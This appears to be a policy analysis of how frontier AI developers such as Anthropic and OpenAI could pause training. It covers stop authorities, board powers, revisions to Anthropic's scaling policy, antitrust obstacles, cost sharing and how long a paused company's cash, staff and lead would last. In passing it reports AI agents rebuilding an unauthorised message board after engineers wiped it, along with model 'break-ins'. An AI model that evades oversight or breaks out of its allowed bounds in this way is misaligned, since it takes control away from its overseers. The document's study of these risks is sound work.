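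The closest parallel would be a board imposing a long pause on an unwilling chief executive. He could tell staff that the directors were wrecking their work and savings, and a rival with spare computing power could offer to hire everyone. To survive the first weekend, the directors would need evidence they could publish on the day they acted, a successor whom staff respect and a plan to protect employees' pay. They would also be wise not to act in the weeks just before a large share sale.

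A board could respond to a staff revolt better in 2026 than OpenAI's board could in 2023. OpenAI's directors can now point to their promise to two attorneys general to consider only the mission. Anthropic buys computing power from several companies, so no single supplier has as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. But Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust by voting, so those who opposed a halt would not need to threaten to leave.

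### Making a stop hold

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every frontier company name one person who can stop training, a release or a running AI agent. They insist that this person be able to order a stop, not just recommend one. They compare this to a rocket launch, where one "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. The person also needs protection from punishment, like Toyota workers who pull a cord to halt the production line.

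A named person can order a pause within minutes, while a board may take days to meet. But naming someone achieves little if the chief executive can promptly dismiss that person. Anthropic could require the consent of the trust, or of the board's safety and risk committee, for such a dismissal. KSL reports that the committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI could require the consent of Kolter's committee.

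The named person's power to stop work also needs a limit, because one person can be wrong. If stopping all research at Anthropic leaves up to $2.4 billion of computing idle each month, a mistaken stop costs up to $80 million a day. A reasonable rule would let that person stop work for two weeks, at a cost of up to about $1.1 billion. The stop would then end unless the board confirmed it. Two weeks is long enough to investigate most alarms, and OpenAI's main halt in training lasted that long.

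Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to test their stop authority in front of outsiders, or admit that they never have. They call an untested stop authority "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's experience supports them. Engineers there wiped a message board that AI agents had been using without permission, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A company that has never practised a full stop may not know every place where its models are running. A rehearsal would lose little work, since engineers routinely save the state of a training run and can resume it later. They could stop one large run for an hour, check that nothing connected to it was still active, and record how long this took.

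A rehearsal can't show whether directors will hold firm when customers are leaving and the share price is falling. Setting the conditions for a pause in advance helps them do so. Stock exchanges, for example, fix the size of price fall that halts trading, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

Requiring a supermajority vote to end a pause is the most direct protection against a board that gives in to pressure. Delaware law lets a company require more than a simple majority for a particular decision. If Anthropic required five votes out of seven to end a pause, any three directors could keep it going. The founders' three directors could therefore block a restart on their own, as could any three of the trust's four. The rule should go in the charter, because changing the charter takes a shareholder vote, whereas directors can often change the bylaws without one.

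The supermajority rule could also let three stubborn directors keep a company idle long after the danger had passed. Directors who know that will be slower to vote for a pause, which could leave the company less safe than it would be without the rule. Letting the threshold drop to a simple majority after six months would reduce both problems. The supermajority would still protect the pause in the early months, when pressure from staff and investors is likely to build faster than evidence about the danger.

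These powers are of little use to people who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's trust as a body for good governance and not for AI safety, and the trustees' careers support that description. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to share its plans for reducing risk with the board, the trust and all full-time staff, but those plans come from the managers whom the trust is supposed to check.

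The trust could hire its own researchers. Ten of them would cost about $13 million a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee, which the company earns in under two hours. They would need to see test results and training plans as early as management does, and report only to the trustees. The trust would also need to control their budget, since a company that wanted to end a pause could otherwise cut the pay of researchers who advised against ending it.

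## Promises and agreements made before a pause

A company can promise publicly, years in advance, to stop work under certain conditions. Investors, customers and staff who come later will know about the promise, and a chief executive who orders a halt can point to it. That should reduce what the company loses in a pause. But the company can also withdraw the promise once keeping it looks likely to hurt the business. Anthropic, which made the best-known promise of this kind, withdrew it in February 2026.

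### Anthropic's pledge and its revisions

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers how it manages catastrophic risk from its models. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and theft. If a model reached the next level of danger before those protections were ready, Anthropic would pause its development and release.

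Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote. They discuss it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

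Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy as they came closer to taking effect. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. That May it narrowed the list of attackers its next security standard had to stop, and began applying the standard the same month. Each change had a reasonable explanation. The three-month interval, for instance, had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. But a policy doesn't constrain a company much if the company can find a good reason for every change.

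The policy did lead Anthropic to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, in order to meet the same standard, ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost.

The higher levels looked much more demanding. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". For a model that could, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one and removed the pledge to pause.

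Anthropic's main stated reason was that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. It also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of its planned protections might be impossible without government help. Williams and Freund add that any such promise gives a company an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because it would then have to pause.

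Anthropic wrote that it was making the change "before we reach these higher levels". It had kept the promise while the burden was manageable. The part it withdrew could have stopped its work and had never been tested.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 contains three commitments about competitors, in its Appendix A.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
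- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, so this threshold may be close.

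Anthropic's commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic expects the pressure to be greatest in that case, but the appendix does not require it to stop. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that rivals create anyway. If a risk report relies largely on that argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

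Anthropic then made three smaller revisions by the end of May, none of which restored the pledge. Version 3.1, in April, stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

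### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

On November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the withdrawn pledge. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Investors still paid more than the planned price range, so the withdrawn pledge evidently did little to deter them, although the statement came too late to influence most orders.

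Williams and Freund argue against the change in more detail. They say the old pledge discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate protections, because the public would have noticed the breach. A pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic believed its own warnings. A risk report in which Anthropic finds the danger unacceptable and then defends going ahead will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's policy, will copy the change.

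Even so, they mildly favour the change. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. In their view, Anthropic's two other options were to keep the pledge and fall behind, or to keep it and use the exception, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little to the danger.

That defence works against an open-ended pledge but much less well against a short one. Anthropic could have promised to halt training for up to four weeks whenever a model crossed a threshold, whatever its rivals were doing. At the spending rates of late 2026, the idle research chips would cost at most about $2.4 billion, and a month is too short for most customers to leave. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge, the loss of its place at the frontier, hardly applies to such a short halt.

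### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

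OpenAI still had the charter on its website when it reorganized in October 2025, but it has never applied this clause to Anthropic, its closest rival. In September 2026 it spoke of an "AGI era" when introducing its own new model, and it kept competing. OpenAI could argue that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI, or not sufficiently aligned with its values. OpenAI alone decides both questions, so it can choose whether the clause applies.

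OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a rule to halt, but the April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The public announcement makes this more demanding than Anthropic's old footnote.

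The newest promise is also the vaguest. On September 6, 2026, nine days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He named no test result that would trigger a slowdown. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

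Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noticed a tension in Pachocki's essay. Its strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that the world needs them to defend against other dangerous AI. Almost any rival's progress could support that argument, so "as needed" could easily come to mean never.

| Promise | What triggers it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if protections are late | Its own model crosses a danger threshold | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
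| Anthropic, 2026: delay while clearly ahead | Clear evidence that no rival is close | No change announced up to version 3.3 |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay to match careful rivals | Strong evidence that all leading rivals are careful | No change announced up to version 3.3 |
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and assist | A careful rival is close to AGI | Never applied to Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025: halt development of a "Critical" model | Its own model reaches the highest danger level | Applied loosely in August 2026, while the company was rewriting the framework |
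| OpenAI, 2026: withhold scaling "as needed" | OpenAI's own judgment | Stated by its chief scientist, with no threshold |

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the summer allow a rough comparison. OpenAI, which still had a rule requiring it to halt, paused some work afterward, while Anthropic, which had dropped its rule, did not. The rule can't be the only reason for the difference, since OpenAI's breach was worse. Anthropic also announced a training delay in November, though no pledge required it. A written rule probably helps a little with short pauses, but no company has yet kept one through an expensive pause.

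### Why a conditional commitment costs less

A conditional commitment is a promise to pause only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals pausing too. A table with two equal companies, A and B, shows why a company loses less this way than by pausing alone.

The costs come from the earlier estimates for a six-month halt. If both companies pause, neither takes the other's customers, so growth is only delayed and each loses 6.7% of its value. A company that pauses alone loses that growth permanently, which costs it 15.8% of its value. Suppose its rival gains the difference, 9.1%.

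The benefits are invented. We assume that an accident that would wipe out both companies becomes 10 percentage points less likely if both pause, and 3 points less likely if only one does. Each cell gives A's result, then B's, as a percentage of company value compared with both continuing.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | +3.3, +3.3 | −12.8, +12.1 |
| **A continues** | +12.1, −12.8 | 0, 0 |

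Both companies prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 12.1 by continuing and 3.3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and loses 12.8 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Axios also compared the industry to.

Now suppose A promises to pause if B does, and to resume as soon as B resumes. B can no longer get 12.1 by continuing while A pauses. It gets 3.3 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, so it should accept. A loses nothing if B refuses.

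The result depends on the figures for the benefits of a pause, which are invented. If a joint pause removed less than 6.7 points of risk, neither company would want one on financial grounds. If it removed more than about 19 points, neither would gain by cheating, even if undetected, and the game would become the stag hunt that Carlsmith described. Executives who disagree about the danger therefore see different incentives, which may explain why some think a pact obviously makes sense and others think it naive.

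Between those two figures, B's incentive to cheat depends on how quickly A would notice if B secretly kept training. Suppose gains build up evenly over the six months and the pause collapses once A finds out. B earns 12.1 × m/6 by cheating for m months before discovery, compared with 3.3 for keeping its word. B gains more by cheating if m is above about 1.6, so inspectors have roughly seven weeks to detect it. Each month of undetected cheating would cost A about 2.1% of its value, or $21 billion at Anthropic's May valuation.

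Real pacts also have to account for more than two companies. A third developer that stays out can take customers from both members, which raises their losses towards what each would lose by pausing alone.

### What inspectors would have to see

According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic has said it would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others have stopped. A credible pause must also specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides disputes.

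Someone with access to a company's systems can fairly easily confirm that a known training run has stopped, but showing that no other run has replaced it is much harder. An inspector would need a full list of the company's computing capacity, including what it rents, and could compare suppliers' bills with the company's records of what its chips were doing. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to identify because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would need to see the jobs themselves, not just a data center's power use.

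Strict conditions can also keep an agreement from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. A developer that promises to pause only once every rival in every country has verifiably paused may have promised almost nothing. A more useful promise would name the companies that must join and the inspectors the developer would accept.

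### From June to November 2026

Anthropic made its conditional offer on June 4 in an essay on recursive self-improvement, becoming the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company was predicting its own behaviour, which is weaker than making a promise.

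On July 28, staff at the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Nolan reported that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The statement's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Despite its name, the statement doesn't call for a slowdown. Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

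On September 3, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies not to wait for the federal government. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate with each other and outsiders could verify.

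Amodei's plan followed on September 12. He proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. By his definition, pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hoped to gain a year or two before models became critically dangerous.

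Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators access, without waiting for other companies to do the same. The evaluators will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a suitable group, and pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This is the most useful step that any company took in 2026 towards a joint pause, because it places little burden on the company and provides part of the inspection that a joint pause needs, as the payoff table shows. However, it verifies only Anthropic's behaviour, and Anthropic needs to know how the other companies are behaving.

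Karpf noted that Altman and Musk both welcomed the plan, though praising a rival's plan is much easier than adopting it. Altman had been moving in this direction since July, when he said that OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement a rare moment but saw other forces still pushing the industry to go faster.

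Mowshowitz reads the October S-1 as showing that Anthropic is willing to slow down alongside others but unwilling to do much alone, as we would expect from the payoff table. Amodei's November rejection of a pause is also consistent with this.

### Competition law

A joint pause may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause could count as one because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

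Even if a court did weigh the companies' reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead, who researches competition law, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the dangers are so large and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost would owe three times the damages it had caused, so lawyers may well advise companies not to take the risk.

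The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the problem. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Felstead considers purely voluntary pauses under this scheme fairly safe and a formal agreement risky. A version in which each company signs separately with the same auditor falls in between. The terms that would make a pause hold, such as duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

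A company takes some legal risk even by publicly offering to pause if others do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks its chief executive made on a call with analysts. Companies are safer asking the government to slow all of them down, because US law protects lobbying.

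European law is no more permissive, since the EU treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike a pause, which is meant to improve safety, their agreement held back a safety technology, but the case shows that regulators will punish companies for jointly slowing an invention.

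Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty. The US Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the usual ways of getting advance clearance often take months, as Just Security points out. On February 23, 2026, they asked for public comments on possible new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

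The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), proposed in Congress in July, would create an exemption allowing competitors to agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the danger and the scope of the restriction, but would not need its approval. The listed dangers include AI that escapes human control and AI that substantially improves itself.

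The exemption applies only if reducing the danger is the agreement's exclusive purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part", and the companies would have to prove this in court. A company that joined a pause partly to cut its computing bill could lose its protection. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by letting Chinese developers catch up. The notices would be secret, but listed companies would still have to tell investors about a material halt.

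Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few companies allowed to agree on a slowdown could use the same meetings to protect their prices. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one with conditions. The Schiff–Banks bill is close to his proposal, and its prior notice requirement gives officials a chance to catch abuse early. Adding an approval step with a short deadline would be safer.

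### Sharing the cost

Companies could also agree to compensate whichever of them has to stop. No frontier developers have announced such a scheme, but US airlines ran one for strikes. Under their Mutual Aid Pact of 1958, airlines that kept flying paid a member whose workers were on strike the extra revenue they earned from its passengers, less the cost of carrying them. The federal regulator approved the pact, but unions complained that it let airlines sit out long strikes, and Congress ended it in 1978.

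In the payoff table, B gains customers worth 9.1% of its value when A pauses alone. If B gave that entire gain to A, A's loss would shrink from 12.8% to 3.7%. At Anthropic's May valuation, 9.1% is about $88 billion, which no company would pay willingly after a rival had paused. Companies might agree to share a smaller part before any of them knows who will need it.

Such a scheme would tempt a company with a weak model to declare a safety problem and collect the money, so independent evaluators would have to confirm each claim. It would also create another legal problem, because in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the Supreme Court allowed competition suits against drug makers that paid rivals to delay cheaper products. The Schiff–Banks bill would let companies give one another "assistance" with AI dangers, including "other resources", but it is unclear whether that covers money.

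Standard business interruption insurance would not cover a voluntary pause, because it pays after physical damage, such as a fire. An insurer could write a special policy that paid out when a named evaluator confirmed a danger. But the insurer would have no past claims to base the price on, and one dangerous discovery could require it to pay every developer it insured.

Governments could buy the computing power that a pause frees, much as the United States pays farmers nearly $2 billion a year to keep environmentally sensitive land out of production. Buying all of Anthropic's research computing for six months would cost up to about $14 billion, and public researchers could use some of that computing power for safety experiments. That is a lot to pay one company, particularly one with about $250 billion in cash and investments.

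A government could instead guarantee loans that a developer used to pay its computing bills during a confirmed safety halt. This would cost taxpayers less and suit OpenAI better, since it is the company more likely to run short of cash. It would be politically difficult. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea within hours after critics called it a bailout. No government has publicly offered either kind of help for a pause.

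### Rules that bind everyone

A law that required every frontier developer to stop at the same threshold would remove much of the competitive loss and, as Felstead notes, most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The industry's leaders say they want something like this. In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as remarkably similar. Pachocki wants the companies' own safety policies to become mandatory standards that auditors or governments enforce.

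Laws already in force in California, New York and the EU require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, a requirement modeled partly on Anthropic's RSP. The EU can also restrict the sale of a dangerous model in Europe. None of these laws requires all developers to stop training at a fixed level of danger.

California's law requires a company to follow the plan it publishes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but a breach would also be embarrassing and could support other lawsuits. A company can still change its plan if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the RSP voluntary. This is sensible legal caution, but it also shows a drawback of enforcing promises that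 companies write for themselves. Careful lawyers will let a company promise less when the promise is more binding.

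## Estimating how long a company can hold out

A paused company has to restart, or give up its place at the frontier, when it runs out of any one of five things: cash, customers, skilled staff, investors' patience or its lead. Having plenty of one does not make up for running out of another, since a company with $200 billion in the bank still needs people who can train a model. A planner should therefore estimate how long each would last by itself and plan around the one that would run out first.

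### Five clocks and their warning signs

Each clock needs a definite stopping point, and a sign that shows up before it.

- **Cash** runs out, for practical purposes, about a year before the bank account is empty. US accounting rules require managers to disclose serious doubt about whether the company can pay its bills over the following year, and few lenders will help after that. The sign is a forecast in which the next 18 months of payments exceed the money on hand.
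- **Customers** have run out when monthly revenue is down by a quarter. The sign is falling usage among the largest customers for two months in a row.
- **Staff** have run out when a fifth of the people who could lead a large training run have left. The sign is a resignation rate in that group well above the rate before the pause.
- **Investors' patience** has run out when the company needs new money and can't get it on terms it can accept. A private company sees backers postponing the next round. A listed one sees its shares fall towards the 30% drop at which the researcher in the earlier example would leave.
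- **The lead** has run out when a rival's model matches the company's best. The sign is a rival's release that comes close in the company's own tests, although rivals may have something stronger that they have not released.

The thresholds of a quarter and a fifth are judgment calls. A company should set its own before it pauses, while nobody has a reason to change them.

### How long the cash would last

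The cash clock is the easiest to calculate:

cash after t months = starting cash + receipts − compute payments − other costs

Take a hypothetical company of Anthropic's reported size and two kinds of pause. In a training-only pause, it stops frontier training but still releases models it has already finished. In a full halt, it releases nothing new either. Existing models stay on sale in both cases. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

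- Starting cash is $250 billion, roughly Anthropic's total after its November share sales.
- Receipts begin at $5.65 billion a month, the third-quarter average. From the first month they fall by 2% a month in a training-only pause and 8% a month in a full halt.
- Compute payments are $5.9 billion a month in the first year, an even spread of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027. After that they are $10.7 billion a month, the middle of the range for late 2027 to 2030.
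- Other costs are $1.9 billion a month. By Rijo's figures, operating costs were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. Taking away computing, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations that used no cash, leaves about $5.7 billion. Some of this is probably pay in shares, so the true cash cost is lower.
- The company cuts nothing, borrows nothing, and earns nothing from interest or from renting out its idle chips.

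| Length of pause | Compute payments | Other costs | Receipts, training-only | Cash left, training-only | Receipts, full halt | Cash left, full halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $249 billion | $2.4 billion | $249 billion |
| Three months | $17.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $16.3 billion | $243 billion | $14.4 billion | $241 billion |
| Twelve months | $70.7 billion | $22.7 billion | $59.6 billion | $216 billion | $41.1 billion | $198 billion |

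A year-long full halt uses about a fifth of the company's money. The money would run out after about 29 months of a full halt or 36 months of a training-only pause. Subtracting the year's warning gives practical limits of about 17 and 24 months.

The pausing company loses money from the first month because its computing bills rise on schedule while its revenue, which was supposed to rise with them, does not. Anthropic, by contrast, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's estimate.

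The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the full halt | Cash after twelve months |
|---|---|
| None | $198 billion |
| Revenue falls 20% a month | $178 billion |
| No revenue at all | $157 billion |
| The pause starts three months later, so that it runs into the dearer period | $183 billion |
| The company never made the November share sales | $80 billion |
| Cash earns 4% interest | $207 billion |
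| A quarter of the freed research chips earn back their cost | $205 billion |

The last change is plausible but uncertain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or customers. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that some leased equipment could prove poorly suited to its needs.

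None of these changes uses up the company's cash within a year, and even with no revenue the cash lasts about two years. The November share sales matter more than any assumption about customers. Without those sales, a company in a full halt would run out of money after about 19 months, so it would have to start warning investors after seven months.

Suppose a poorer company has OpenAI's reported revenue of $10 billion a quarter, a computing bill of $12.5 billion a quarter, the same other costs as above and $60 billion in cash. The cash figure is invented, because OpenAI has not disclosed its own. In a full halt, this company would run out of money after about 14 months, and it would have to disclose doubts about its survival after only two.

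### Customers, staff and investors

If a company loses 8% of its revenue each month, its revenue will be down by a quarter after about three and a half months. At 2% a month, that takes 14 months. Both figures are based on losses starting on the first day of the pause, so a two-month lead would add about two months to each.

How long staff will stay is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has published departure figures for a paused AI company. SignalFire estimates that Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for two years, which implies that it lost about 0.9% of them a month. If key people left at that rate for the first two months of a pause and at four times that rate afterwards, a fifth of them would be gone after about seven and a half months. If the later rate were ten times normal, it would take about four months. The multiples are guesses, but they show how much depends on whether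 people believe the work will resume.

In a company like Anthropic, which has already collected its money, investors' patience lasts about as long as the cash. A private company that must raise money every three to five months can hold out only until the next raise.

### How long a lead lasts

A reasonable estimate is that the best American company leads the second-best by one to three months, based on how soon OpenAI's models caught up with Claude Fable 5.

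Countries have longer leads than companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that if all American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A company that pauses alone does not get this extra time, because Chinese developers can keep copying its American rivals. Those rivals will probably overtake it before Chinese developers do.

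All these leads shrink when rivals speed up, and there is good evidence that at least one company has. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of METR's November report, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about 29 points a year instead of 15. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

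The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because of this report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They count 80% of an extra speed of 0.9, which adds about 0.7 to the normal speed of 1. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

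The companies' own accounts support the new forecasts, though Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people doubt them, and test scores are easier to raise than research is to automate. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked, up from less than one day before June. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

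This speed-up increases what a company loses by pausing for a month. The company now gives up about 2.4 points of progress on METR's scale, compared with about 1.3 before, and it stops improving the tool that does much of its research while its rivals' tools get better.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. Suppose the speedup keeps growing at the same rate, and a rival gets all of it while another company pauses for six months from November. In those six months, the rival makes as much progress as it would have made in about 12 months without AI. When the paused company restarts, it works at 1.7 times the pace without AI and the rival at 2.4 times, so the gap keeps widening.

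A company that falls behind during a pause can narrow the gap afterwards by learning from what others have published and released. China's progress shows that following is easier than leading. The company's chip orders also keep arriving during the pause, so it restarts with more computing power than it had before. But if a rival gets a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a company that was paused for most of that year might never catch up.

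The same forecasts are also the best argument for pausing. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or greatly slow development, ideally across the whole industry. The speed-up makes a pause more damaging to the company but also makes continuing more dangerous, so it doesn't settle whether a company should pause. However, a company that pauses should expect to fall behind sooner than past gaps between releases suggest.

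### Reading the clocks together

For the hypothetical company, the estimates compare as follows.

| Clock | Training-only pause | Full halt | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 24 months | 17 months | The company pays every bill and cuts nothing |
| Customers | 14 months | 3–4 months | Revenue falls 2% or 8% a month from the first day |
| Staff | 4–8 months | 4–8 months | Key people leave at four to ten times the normal rate after two months |
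| Investors' patience | About 24 months | About 17 months | The company is listed and its founders control the vote; otherwise 3–5 months |
| Lead | 1–3 months | 1–3 months | Rivals release models as often as in 2026 |

After two weeks, none of the five clocks has run out. After three months, the company has probably lost its lead and, in a full halt, customers are close to the threshold. After twelve months, the company has lost its lead and too many of its key people in either kind of pause, but still has about $200 billion.

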